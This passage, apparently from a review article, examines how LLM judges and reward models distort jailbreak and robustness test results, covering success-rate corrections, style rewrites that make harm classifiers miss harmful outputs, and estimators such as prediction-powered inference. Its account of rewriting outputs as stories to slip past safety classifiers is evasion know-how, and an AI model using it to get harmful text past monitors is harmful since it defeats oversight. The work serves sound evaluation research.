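Mu also used a set of 330 outputs without any refusals, of which people marked 73 (22%) as successful attacks. StrongREJECT's accuracy on this set was 93.0%, compared with 78% for a judge that labeled every attack a failure. The published scores imply that about 81% of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged as successful attacks had also been marked as successful by people. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself bring judges close to chance. The comparison with Schwinn and colleagues isn't exact, because they used a smaller version of StrongREJECT trained for the task, while Mu prompted a 27-billion-parameter model with StrongREJECT's instructions.

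The audit establishes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Once StrongREJECT has flagged an output, checking it with another of these judges reveals little about whether it is really harmful. This matters because only flagged outputs count towards the attack success rate.

Schwinn and colleagues found that human raters judged outputs from late in an automated attack no more harmful than those from early on. But every labelled output had already passed StrongREJECT's threshold, so the attack could still have increased the number of harmful outputs without making the flagged ones worse.

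### Scaling the success rate by precision

Schwinn and colleagues correct the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. In their main example, a sampling-based attack has the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

This correction removes false positives but does not restore missed cases. For single outputs with a true harmful rate of θ, the number of true positives as a share of all outputs is TPR × θ, so

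reported rate × precision = TPR × θ.

The result equals θ only if the judge misses no harmful outputs. Since precision can't be above 1, the correction can never raise the reported success rate, even when that rate is already too low. Suppose 40% of outputs are harmful and a judge has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.05. The reported rate is then 27%, and multiplying it by the judge's precision of 0.89 gives 24%, which is further from the true 40%. Schwinn and colleagues could not estimate StrongREJECT's TPR because they had no labels for the outputs it scored as harmless.

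The correction can also be too severe when a test counts a request as successful if any output is harmful. If 22% of flags are right, a request with one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success. With five, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71% if the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request for this reason. The increase is probably smaller in practice, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request is likely to wrongly flag similar ones.

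### Response style and missed harm

Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the new versions matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting rarely changed whether an output was harmful.

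The story versions had the largest effect. Each 2 percentage points in the table correspond to one output.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed: original | As stories | Harmless outputs flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

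With the story style, the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful outputs, too many to dismiss as chance. It also flagged fewer harmless ones, so the style made it less likely to label any output harmful. The apparent attack success rate on these outputs fell from 55% to 39%, although the true rate stayed at 50%. With LLaMA Guard 3, the apparent rate rose from 54% to 58%, a difference of only four outputs.

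News style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses to 24%, while bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. A judge's error rates can thus depend on features of an answer that are unrelated to harm. If one attack tends to produce lists and another stories, the HarmBench classifier will underrate the second attack even if both produce equally harmful answers.

### One set of outputs, four success rates

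The effect of the choice of judge is clearest when several judges score the same outputs. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation data, each labelled by three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the output complied with the harmful request.

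The published figures imply that people marked 270 of the outputs as harmful. Each judge's precision and recall (true positive rate) then determine how many outputs it flagged, and so the success rate it would report.

| Labelled by | Precision | Recall | Outputs marked harmful | Attack success rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | – | – | 270 | 45.3% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
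| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same outputs give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference between a weak model and a very safe one. Scaling by precision brings the classifier's rate within about a point of the human figure, but makes the other three rates slightly worse. Gao recommends reporting the scaled rate alongside the original, and notes that scaling doesn't fix low recall.

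You can't tell from accuracy alone what kind of errors a judge makes. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 57% of the outputs, which matches the average in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-3B did so by calling almost everything harmless, whereas the audit tested judges only on outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, rightly or wrongly.

The spread between judges would probably be smaller if the prompted judges were better. Gao used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, compressed them to run on a single inexpensive processor and did not tune their instructions. The prompted judges in Mu's comparison, which ran on a larger and newer model, did much better. The classifier may also have had an advantage because HarmBench's developers created this dataset to validate it. Gao found, as did Eiras and colleagues, that text designed to mislead a judge can cause many more errors than these.

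A judge can report different attack success rates for two equally safe models even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which both models produce harmful output half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's outputs, yet the judge reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. By the formula for the observed rate, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second.

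Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which rule-based and GPT-4 judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models' replies. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each tested model and attack.

### Why a reference answer helps

The judge that made results more stable in *Flaw or Artifact?* only had to decide whether a reply matched a reference answer. This setup also worked well in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, where the judge agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 replies. A stronger judge from another developer agreed with the first judge on 92.8%.

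Giving a judge a reference answer doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. This tendency should do little harm when the reference is correct, because the judge's knowledge usually agrees with it.

Responses to harmful requests can't be checked against a single correct answer, so the judge must decide how much detail counts as help and whether a disclaimer or a mistake makes a response harmless. Researchers often leave these criteria vague, and sometimes it isn't clear that the request itself is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities in one published test and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. When the standard is this uncertain, some apparent judge errors are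 disagreements about which requests and responses count as harmful.

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives judges something closer to a reference. For each of 200 harmful requests, it lists specific points, 4.3 on average, that an answer useful to the attacker would contain, and the judge checks which are present. This reduced the variance between three judge models by at least 76% compared with other scoring systems. Judges that agree can still be wrong, but Mu's results also favour structured criteria over a single overall verdict.

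The best attack scored about 30% on *GuidedBench*, while the success rates reported for some of the attacks on earlier benchmarks were above 90%. Judge error explains only part of this gap, because Huang and colleagues also rewrote most of the requests and gave partial credit. Their score is the average share of points that an answer contains, so an answer with half of the points counts as half a success.

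Attacks also change the answers more than a new prompt template does. A template might change how a model states its choice, but the judge can still look for that choice. An attack can lead a model to write something that looks like compliance but gives no help, or to give real help in an unusual style. The judge then has to assess the content itself, in text unlike the examples its developers used to validate it.

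Finally, many safety tests generate a large number of outputs per request and count the request as successful if the judge flags any of them, so one false positive can make a failed attack count as a success. In a benchmark with one reply per question, each mistake changes the result for only one question, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack had 392 chances per request and the other had one. With 392 independent chances, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report a 98% success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

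The counting rule has a large effect even without a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with settings that made its answers vary widely. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study using the same requests reported 88% for its most successful attack on that model, though with a different judge.

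## Training reward models to ignore surface changes

Developers can make a reward model less sensitive to rewording by including reworded text in its training. The method Wu and colleagues propose with their benchmark, reWordBench, roughly halves the drop in ranking accuracy that rewording causes on chat questions. However, around half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original text. Methods that also teach the reward model which changes matter seem to avoid this loss of accuracy.

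The papers that propose these methods mostly test rankings. They don't measure how much a typo in the prompt changes the score of the same answer, which matters most for a drop-rate test.

### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Wu and colleagues started with a set of rated responses and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each one. If x is the prompt, y the response, ỹ its paraphrase and s the rating, the training loss for one response is

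(R(x, y) − s)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))².

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second is a penalty that grows as the scores of the response and its paraphrase move apart, and α, which they set to 10, controls its weight. For comparison, they also trained a model that treats the paraphrases as ordinary extra data, with the loss

(R(x, y) − s)² + (R(x, ỹ) − s)².

Suppose the rating is 3. A model that gives 4 to both the response and its paraphrase has a loss of 1 with the penalty and 2 with the extra data. A model that gives 3.5 to the response and 2.5 to the paraphrase has a loss of 10.25 with the penalty and 0.5 with the extra data. The penalty therefore favours the first model because it is consistent, even though its scores are further from the rating.

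A model can also reduce the penalty by compressing its scores. If every score moves halfway towards the average, the penalty falls to a quarter, although the model is no better at telling a paraphrase from a worse answer. Compression doesn't change rankings, so it can't explain the accuracy results below. But a smaller change in score after a perturbation is an improvement only if the gap between good and bad answers has shrunk by a smaller proportion.

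### Where the smaller drops come from

The table shows the drop in ranking accuracy, in percentage points, across the reWordBench transformations. The last two columns compare the model trained with the penalty to the standard model, and they add up to the reduction in the drop, apart from rounding.

| Category | Drop, standard | Drop, paraphrases as data | Drop, penalty | Loss of clean accuracy | Gain in transformed accuracy |
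|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

In every category, the model trained with the penalty has the smallest drop in accuracy from clean to transformed text, so by that measure it is the most robust. On Safety, though, the standard model is more accurate on both clean items (84.6% against 78.9%) and transformed ones (75.3% against 73.1%), which makes it the better choice for judging safety questions. On Chat Hard, more than half of the reduction in the drop comes from lower accuracy on clean items.

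The size of the drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself. Accuracy on transformed text is more useful for choosing a judge for messy text, and accuracy on clean text shows how much the change in training reduced performance there.

Lower starting accuracy leaves less room for a drop, but it doesn't explain the whole improvement. On Chat Hard, the transformations removed about 80% of the standard model's lead over random guessing (from 20.6 points to 4.1) and 53% of the other model's (from 16.4 to 7.7).

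Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on the transformed benchmark a better guide to real quality, because a model can score well on the original by overfitting to it. Clean accuracy fell least in Reasoning, the category with the boxed answers, so the overall loss is hard to explain as the harmless removal of shortcuts such as preferring boxed answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the Safety result to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

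### Transfer to other changes

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also reduced the accuracy drop under the other transformations, from 17.1 to 8.9 points on Chat Hard and from 15.9 to 8.3 on Chat. Accuracy on transformed inputs rose in three of the four categories, so the smaller drop isn't just a result of lower accuracy on the original inputs.

The results on paraphrases are less impressive. Training on paraphrases reduced the accuracy drop from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard. Because the model trained on paraphrases also lost clean accuracy, it must have ranked paraphrased Chat Hard pairs about 4 points less accurately than the standard model. On Reasoning, the drop grew from 4.9 to 5.5, though it's unclear which items this covers, since the benchmark's description excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.

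The same language model wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, so even the good results may partly reflect the reward model's familiarity with that model's style. The comparison between the penalty and extra data also isn't quite fair, because the penalty has a weight of 10 and the extra data a weight of 1. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, found that adding an explicit consistency term to training on paraphrased instructions had no measurable benefit.

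Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, retested a paraphrase penalty on reward models and left it out of their combined method because it gave limited gains. Their test is harsher than reWordBench because it searches through up to 512 steps of edits for a version of the rejected response that outscores the chosen one, whereas reWordBench applies each transformation without using the score. The penalty may help with ordinary rewording but fail against this kind of search.

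Wu and colleagues also used their reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. Answers chosen with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons against answers chosen with the standard one. The evidence for this improvement again comes from an automatic judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which also wrote the paraphrases. Among answers of nearly equal length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each rate is based on 100 to 250 comparisons and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the 52% rate is indistinguishable from a tie.

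### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that searches for responses a particular reward model misjudges. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM uses a language model trained to write the preferred kind of response. At each step, this model proposes its five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and REFORM picks one that the reward model scores low, while trying to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that the reward model scores high.

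Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the training pairs. They kept the responses that reversed the reward model's ranking, added them to the training data with the correct labels, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They describe this as 5% more data, but the published totals grew by 10%, presumably because each pair can produce two new examples.

The reported improvement in robustness averages 35% to 45% across padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalisation, although results for capitalisation were slightly worse. Clean accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, these differences amount to 3 and 9 pairs, too few to show whether the method lowers clean accuracy.

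One variant lost most of its ability to tell better responses from worse ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the existing reward model further on the corrected mistakes alone, its clean accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to guessing. Adding a term meant to preserve the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3%. The corrections evidently have to be mixed with ordinary examples.

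The robustness test alters only the preferred response, so it counts some reasonable score reductions as failures. In one example, padding turns a clear answer about the burka into a very long sentence that starts by repeating the user's question. The published scores appear to show that the original reward model gave this text −15.4, while the retrained one gave it 4.5 and the unpadded answer only 3.8. If so, the retrained model ranks the worse version higher.

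Pathmanathan and Huang argue that readability is mainly the responsibility of the language model that writes the answers. This may be acceptable in training, where limits on how far the language model can change keep it from writing unreadable text, but it is a problem in measurement, because a perturbed prompt may make the tested model ramble.

### Keeping scores centred on zero

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, doesn't use perturbed text. A batch is the group of response pairs that the training algorithm processes together. The method adds to the usual preference loss the term

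λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²,

where λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues found that standard training makes some of the network's internal representations very large, which leads to overconfident scores, and they intend the new term to restrain extreme scores.

The formula does this only indirectly. Scores of 50 and −50 average zero, so they incur no penalty. The paper's gradient (the direction in which training pushes each score) matches a penalty on the square of each score instead, so the formula or the gradient must be wrong.

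As printed, the term mainly fixes the zero point of the scale. Because batches contain different prompts, the term also weakly discourages differences in score level between prompts, which preference training otherwise leaves unconstrained. In principle, this could reduce a uniform penalty for misspelled prompts. But Hong and colleagues use "robustness" to mean accuracy on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar language models, and they did not test typos. Centring the scores also brings the denominator of the drop rate close to zero.

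On RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer in the hard setting, a larger λ had the following effect on accuracy.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The model with the largest λ is less sensitive to style but no better at finding errors. Its gains on hard comparisons are about equal to its losses on the others. It may still suit a robustness test if the perturbations change the style of the answers.

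Hong and colleagues report that using their reward model in RLHF raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, from 8.41% to 9.02%. This is a gain of 0.6 points, or 7% in relative terms. The effect on length was larger, with the average answer 39% shorter than with the standard reward model.

### Teaching both invariance and discrimination

The trade-off between stability and accuracy isn't inevitable. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds two kinds of training pair. In one, a language model improves or damages an answer in a single respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, two answers appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally because neither is any use. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for such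 a tie is

−½ × [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table shows ranking accuracy for reward models built from Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| Type of reward model | Training | Clean | Transformed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two responses | Standard | 81.2 | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| Compares two responses | Crome | 87.8 | 72.7 | 15.1 |
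| Scores one response | Standard | 79.1 | 61.5 | 17.7 |
| Scores one response | Crome | 85.5 | 69.8 | 15.7 |

Here the drop shrinks even though clean accuracy rises. The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because reWordBench was not public and had to be rebuilt for the Crome tests. On held-out data from the same source as the training set, Crome was about half a point less accurate than standard training.

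Crome's training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the additions, so some of the improvement may come from what Gemini has learned about what makes an answer good. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them instead, transformed accuracy for the model that compares two responses rose to 67.9%, compared with 72.7% when Gemini wrote them. Crome also tries treating paraphrases as ties and warns that a paraphrase can change the content by accident.

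For random edits and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues use a loss that penalises the reward model only if the altered response scores higher than the original. The model can therefore still score an answer lower for typos, rather than having to give both versions the same score. They found that training against one kind of attack often doesn't protect against others, but combining several kinds can improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy.

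Work on other kinds of models supports teaching a model both to ignore differences that shouldn't matter and to respond to those that should. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* trained language models to treat demographic groups alike. At the strongest setting, training only on cases where the group shouldn't matter reduced accuracy on questions where the difference between groups does matter. Training on both kinds of cases improved that accuracy.

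*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained networks to ignore additions to a graph that leave the answer unchanged. The networks also became less responsive to additions that do change the answer. A test that edited the original part of the graph instead would have missed this loss and suggested that the networks could still distinguish changes that affect the answer from those that don't.

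A reward model trained to ignore typos should be tested on one-letter changes that alter the question, such as "RAM" to "ROM". Showing that the model still prefers a correct essay to an incorrect one wouldn't be enough.

Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and treats nearly equal scores as ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) measures how often a reward model separates good answers from bad ones and how often it gives equally good answers equivalent scores. Grouping similar scores improved the average of the two measures for every reward model tested. But that average can improve even if the model separates good answers from bad ones less often. The paper also rescales the scores for each prompt separately, which removes any shift that affects all answers to a prompt.

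*ConsistRM* (2026) trains generative reward models without human labels, partly by rewarding consistency. This is risky because a model can be consistently wrong.

### Using the same perturbations for training and testing

It is legitimate to train a judge on the perturbations used in a robustness test, although training the tested model on them would be cheating. The test measures the tested model's ability to cope with typos, not the judge's, and it works better if typos in the prompt don't affect the judge. Whether the training makes the test fairer depends mainly on which text the developer perturbed.

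Wu and colleagues' penalty compares paraphrased responses. A drop-rate test instead needs a judge that ignores changes to the prompt, so the more suitable penalty would be

α × (R(x, y) − R(x̃, y))²,

where x̃ is the perturbed prompt. The difference in brackets is the judge effect itself. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts and found that it worked less well in preliminary experiments. But if they judged it by ranking accuracy, they could have missed its main benefit, which is to prevent uniform shifts in score.

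Training the judge to ignore typos and clumsy wording in responses could make a drop-rate test worse, because the judge would miss real damage to the tested model's answers.

A judge trained on substitutions that change a question's meaning, like the altered date in TREvaL, would learn that the same answer suits two different questions. A test that used the same method would count this mistake as successful invariance, so the developer needs to verify that the perturbations preserve meaning before using them for training or testing.

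Training the judge on only some of the perturbations in a test can also distort comparisons between perturbations. If the judge has learned to ignore typos but still gives lower scores for synonyms, the tested models will look more sensitive to synonyms than to typos, even if both damage their answers equally.

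## How to check and correct the judge within a robustness test

During a robustness test, an experimenter can make a few extra calls to the judge for each prompt to measure how much of a score drop comes from the judge's reaction to the perturbed prompt. Checking whether the judge is right about the answers requires human labels.

### The control scores

The basic test scores each answer only next to the prompt that produced it. A test that checks its judge adds four steps:

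1. Score the new answer next to the clean prompt. Subtracting this from the original answer's score gives the answer effect.
2. Score the original answer next to the perturbed prompt, so that only the prompt changes.
3. Have the tested model answer the clean prompt a second time, and score that answer. This shows how much scores vary without any perturbation.
4. Score a clearly worse answer next to both prompts. If the judge barely separates it from the original, it can't detect damage caused by the perturbation either.

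The table gives invented average scores for 1,000 prompts with typos.

| Answer | Next to clean prompt | Next to perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer to the clean prompt | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Second answer to the clean prompt | 7.8 | – |
| Answer to the perturbed prompt | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Worse answer | 4.8 | 4.5 |

In the basic test, the score drops 1.4 points, from 8.0 to 6.6. When the judge scores the new answer with the clean prompt, the answer is only 0.6 below the original, so the other 0.8 is the judge effect.

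The typos account for only part of the 0.6 points. The second answer to the same clean prompt scores 0.2 below the first. If the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the experimenter chose prompts whose original answers were unusually good or long, as may have happened in TREvaL. The fair comparison is then between 7.8 and 7.4, which means the typos lowered the tested model's score by 0.4 points, less than a third of the measured drop.

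When only the prompt changes, the original answer's score drops by 0.9 points and the worse answer's score drops by 0.3. This judge therefore lowers the scores of good answers more, which would make a better model look more fragile in the test.

The score gap between an ordinary answer and a worse one also provides a unit for measuring losses. The gap here is 3.0 points, so a loss of 0.4 is 13% of it. Unlike the drop rate, this percentage stays the same if someone adds a constant to every score. It depends on how bad the worse answers are, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same set of worse answers.

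*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes one way to produce such answers. The harness rewrites responses so that they clearly violate the grading criteria but keep their topic and structure, then checks that the judge changes its verdict. A test with perturbed prompts also needs good answers to similar but different questions, such as one about ROM instead of RAM. Otherwise, a judge that ignored the prompt would pass step 2.

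A judge can also look stable because it gives almost everything the same score, which only step 4 would reveal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a newer Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals it graded, though it wrote a different justification for each.

Prompted judges need one more control because they can give different verdicts on identical input. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at an ordinary randomness setting. Repeating some of the calls measures this variation. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a different control, adding a random string to the judge's instructions and telling the judge to ignore it. If the random string changes scores as much as a typo does, the judge is unstable in general rather than sensitive to typos in particular.

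### When the clean prompt is the wrong standard

Scoring against the clean prompt assumes that the perturbation did not change the request. The strongest word swapping in TREvaL turned the question about Veronica into "veronica the is meaning of what in english?" Beaver-7B replied by explaining the word "what". That reply is off topic for the clean prompt but reasonable given the words the model received. In the control scores, it would count as damage to the tested model.

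The problem is worse in safety tests. *Jagged Judges* points out that the exact wording of a prompt or policy can decide whether something is a violation, so a paraphrase that would not matter in question answering may change the correct verdict.

To check whether the clean prompt is a fair standard for its perturbed version, the experimenter can show people only the perturbed version and ask what the user wants. The standard is fair if they describe the original request. If they describe a different request, as they would for a question with an altered date, the prompt doesn't belong in the test. Some prompts will be too garbled for people to agree on, and the experimenter should report those separately. It is safest to do this before looking at any scores, so that they can't influence which prompts stay in.

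### Correcting a pass rate

The control scores do not reveal errors that the judge makes with both prompts. If typos make the tested model write longer answers and the judge overrates long answers, the measured answer effect will be too small, even though every score uses the clean prompt. Finding such errors requires people to grade some of the answers.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the correction reverses the earlier formula for the observed pass rate, which is the same as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ, where θ is the true rate. Subtracting FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

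θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language model judges. To estimate the two error rates, the experimenter has people grade a random sample of answers, then counts how many good answers and how many bad answers the judge passed.

In the running example, the true pass rate is 0.80 for clean prompts and 0.70 for perturbed ones. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 on clean prompts, but the perturbation lowers its TPR to 0.8. The measured pass rates are therefore 0.76 and 0.62.

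| Error rates used for perturbed answers | Clean rate | Perturbed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Measured on clean prompts (0.9 and 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Measured on perturbed prompts (0.8 and 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The estimator recovers the true gap when it uses the judge's correct error rates. If it uses error rates measured on clean prompts instead, its estimate is twice the true gap, which is worse than making no correction.

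When both conditions share the same error rates, FPR cancels and the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by TPR − FPR. This correction can enlarge a gap but never change its sign. In the earlier case where the judge passed more bad answers and the observed gap was −0.02, correcting with the clean error rates would give −0.03, although the true gap is 0.10.

The same failure occurs in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but uncorrected verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers increased the deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model reduced it to 0.2 points, but the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from about −64 to +53 because the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct and incorrect answers apart.

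Finding no significant difference in the judge's error rates between two models isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in TPR − FPR between the two models included zero, but using shared error rates still produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were practically equal.

People should therefore label a random sample of answers from each condition. Hua and colleagues did this in *Flaw or Artifact?*, with human labels for replies to all 12 prompt templates. The labellers should see the clean prompt and not know which condition an answer came from, because sloppy prompts could affect their judgment too.

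The estimator also needs error rates measured on the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) combines a detection rate for types of failure with a failure rate for single turns of a conversation, and warns that their units differ. Similarly, error rates for single answers can't correct an attack success rate that counts a request as successful if any of many answers is harmful.

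Sampling error can push the observed rate below the judge's false positive rate, which makes the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both the data and the judge's error rates and recalculating the estimate each time. In a robustness test, the resampling should keep the clean and perturbed versions of each prompt together.

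Corrections without human labels are riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* removes a judge's preference for longer texts. This helped when the extra length was padding. But on a set of summaries where people also tended to prefer longer texts, the judge identified 43% of the best summaries after the correction, down from 52%. The judge's scores alone can't show which case applies.

### Prediction-powered inference

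Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels without estimating TPR or FPR. The estimate is

judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over the labelled answers.

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 5,000 answers to perturbed prompts. People label a random sample of 500 of these answers and pass 69%, while the judge passes 61% of the same 500. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too low on the sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 5,000 is 62 + 8 = 70%.

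The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample from the same condition. Labels from clean prompts alone don't correct the gap between conditions. In the running example, the judge is 4 points too strict on clean prompts, so adding 4 points to both conditions would leave the observed gap at 14 points.

A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

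human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Experimenters usually choose the value that gives the narrowest interval.

PPI++ suits reward models because it estimates the average human rating, and the arbitrary scale of the reward scores doesn't affect that estimate. Adding 10 to every reward score doesn't change it because the constant cancels in the brackets, and λ converts the reward model's units into those of the human ratings.

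*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The table applies the published variance formulas to the perturbed prompts in the running example, with 500 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 points |
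| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.8 points |
| PPI | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than averaging the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the estimator to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes comparing chatbots, was accurate enough.

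Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the labelled answers have a different true pass rate from the rest, while PPI does not. This advantage depends on the judge having the same true and false positive rates in both sets, and a perturbation may make them differ. Labelling a random sample of answers from each condition avoids the problem for either method.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, only PPI++ clearly got the sign of the difference right. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true lead of 4.8. The estimates with the second judge were also too high. All the estimates used labels from the same random third of the questions, so the error may come from one unlucky sample rather than a flaw in the method.

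With 40 labels or fewer, choosing λ from the data makes the intervals too narrow, according to *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026), which fixes λ at 1 for its human-labelled data. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier results don't influence which answers people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is one of several papers that relax this assumption.

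### How many labels a small gap needs

Suppose the true pass rate falls from 80% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be at most 0.05 / 2.8, or about 0.018. With n human labels per condition and no judge, the variance of the estimated gap is

(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n = 0.3475 / n.

Setting this equal to 0.018², before rounding, gives n ≈ 1,090, or about 2,180 labels in total.

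A judge reduces this number by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, according to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026). With the error rates of the running example, the squared correlation is 0.43 for clean prompts and 0.30 for perturbed ones, so the test needs about 700 human labels per condition.

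Labelling both answers to the same prompts is more efficient still. If the perturbation turns a good answer into a bad one for 10% of prompts and a bad answer into a good one for 5%, the variance of the difference is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475 per prompt, and about 460 prompts are enough.

| Design | Human labels only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each condition | 2,180 labels | 1,400 labels |
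| Same prompts in both conditions | 930 labels | 750 labels |

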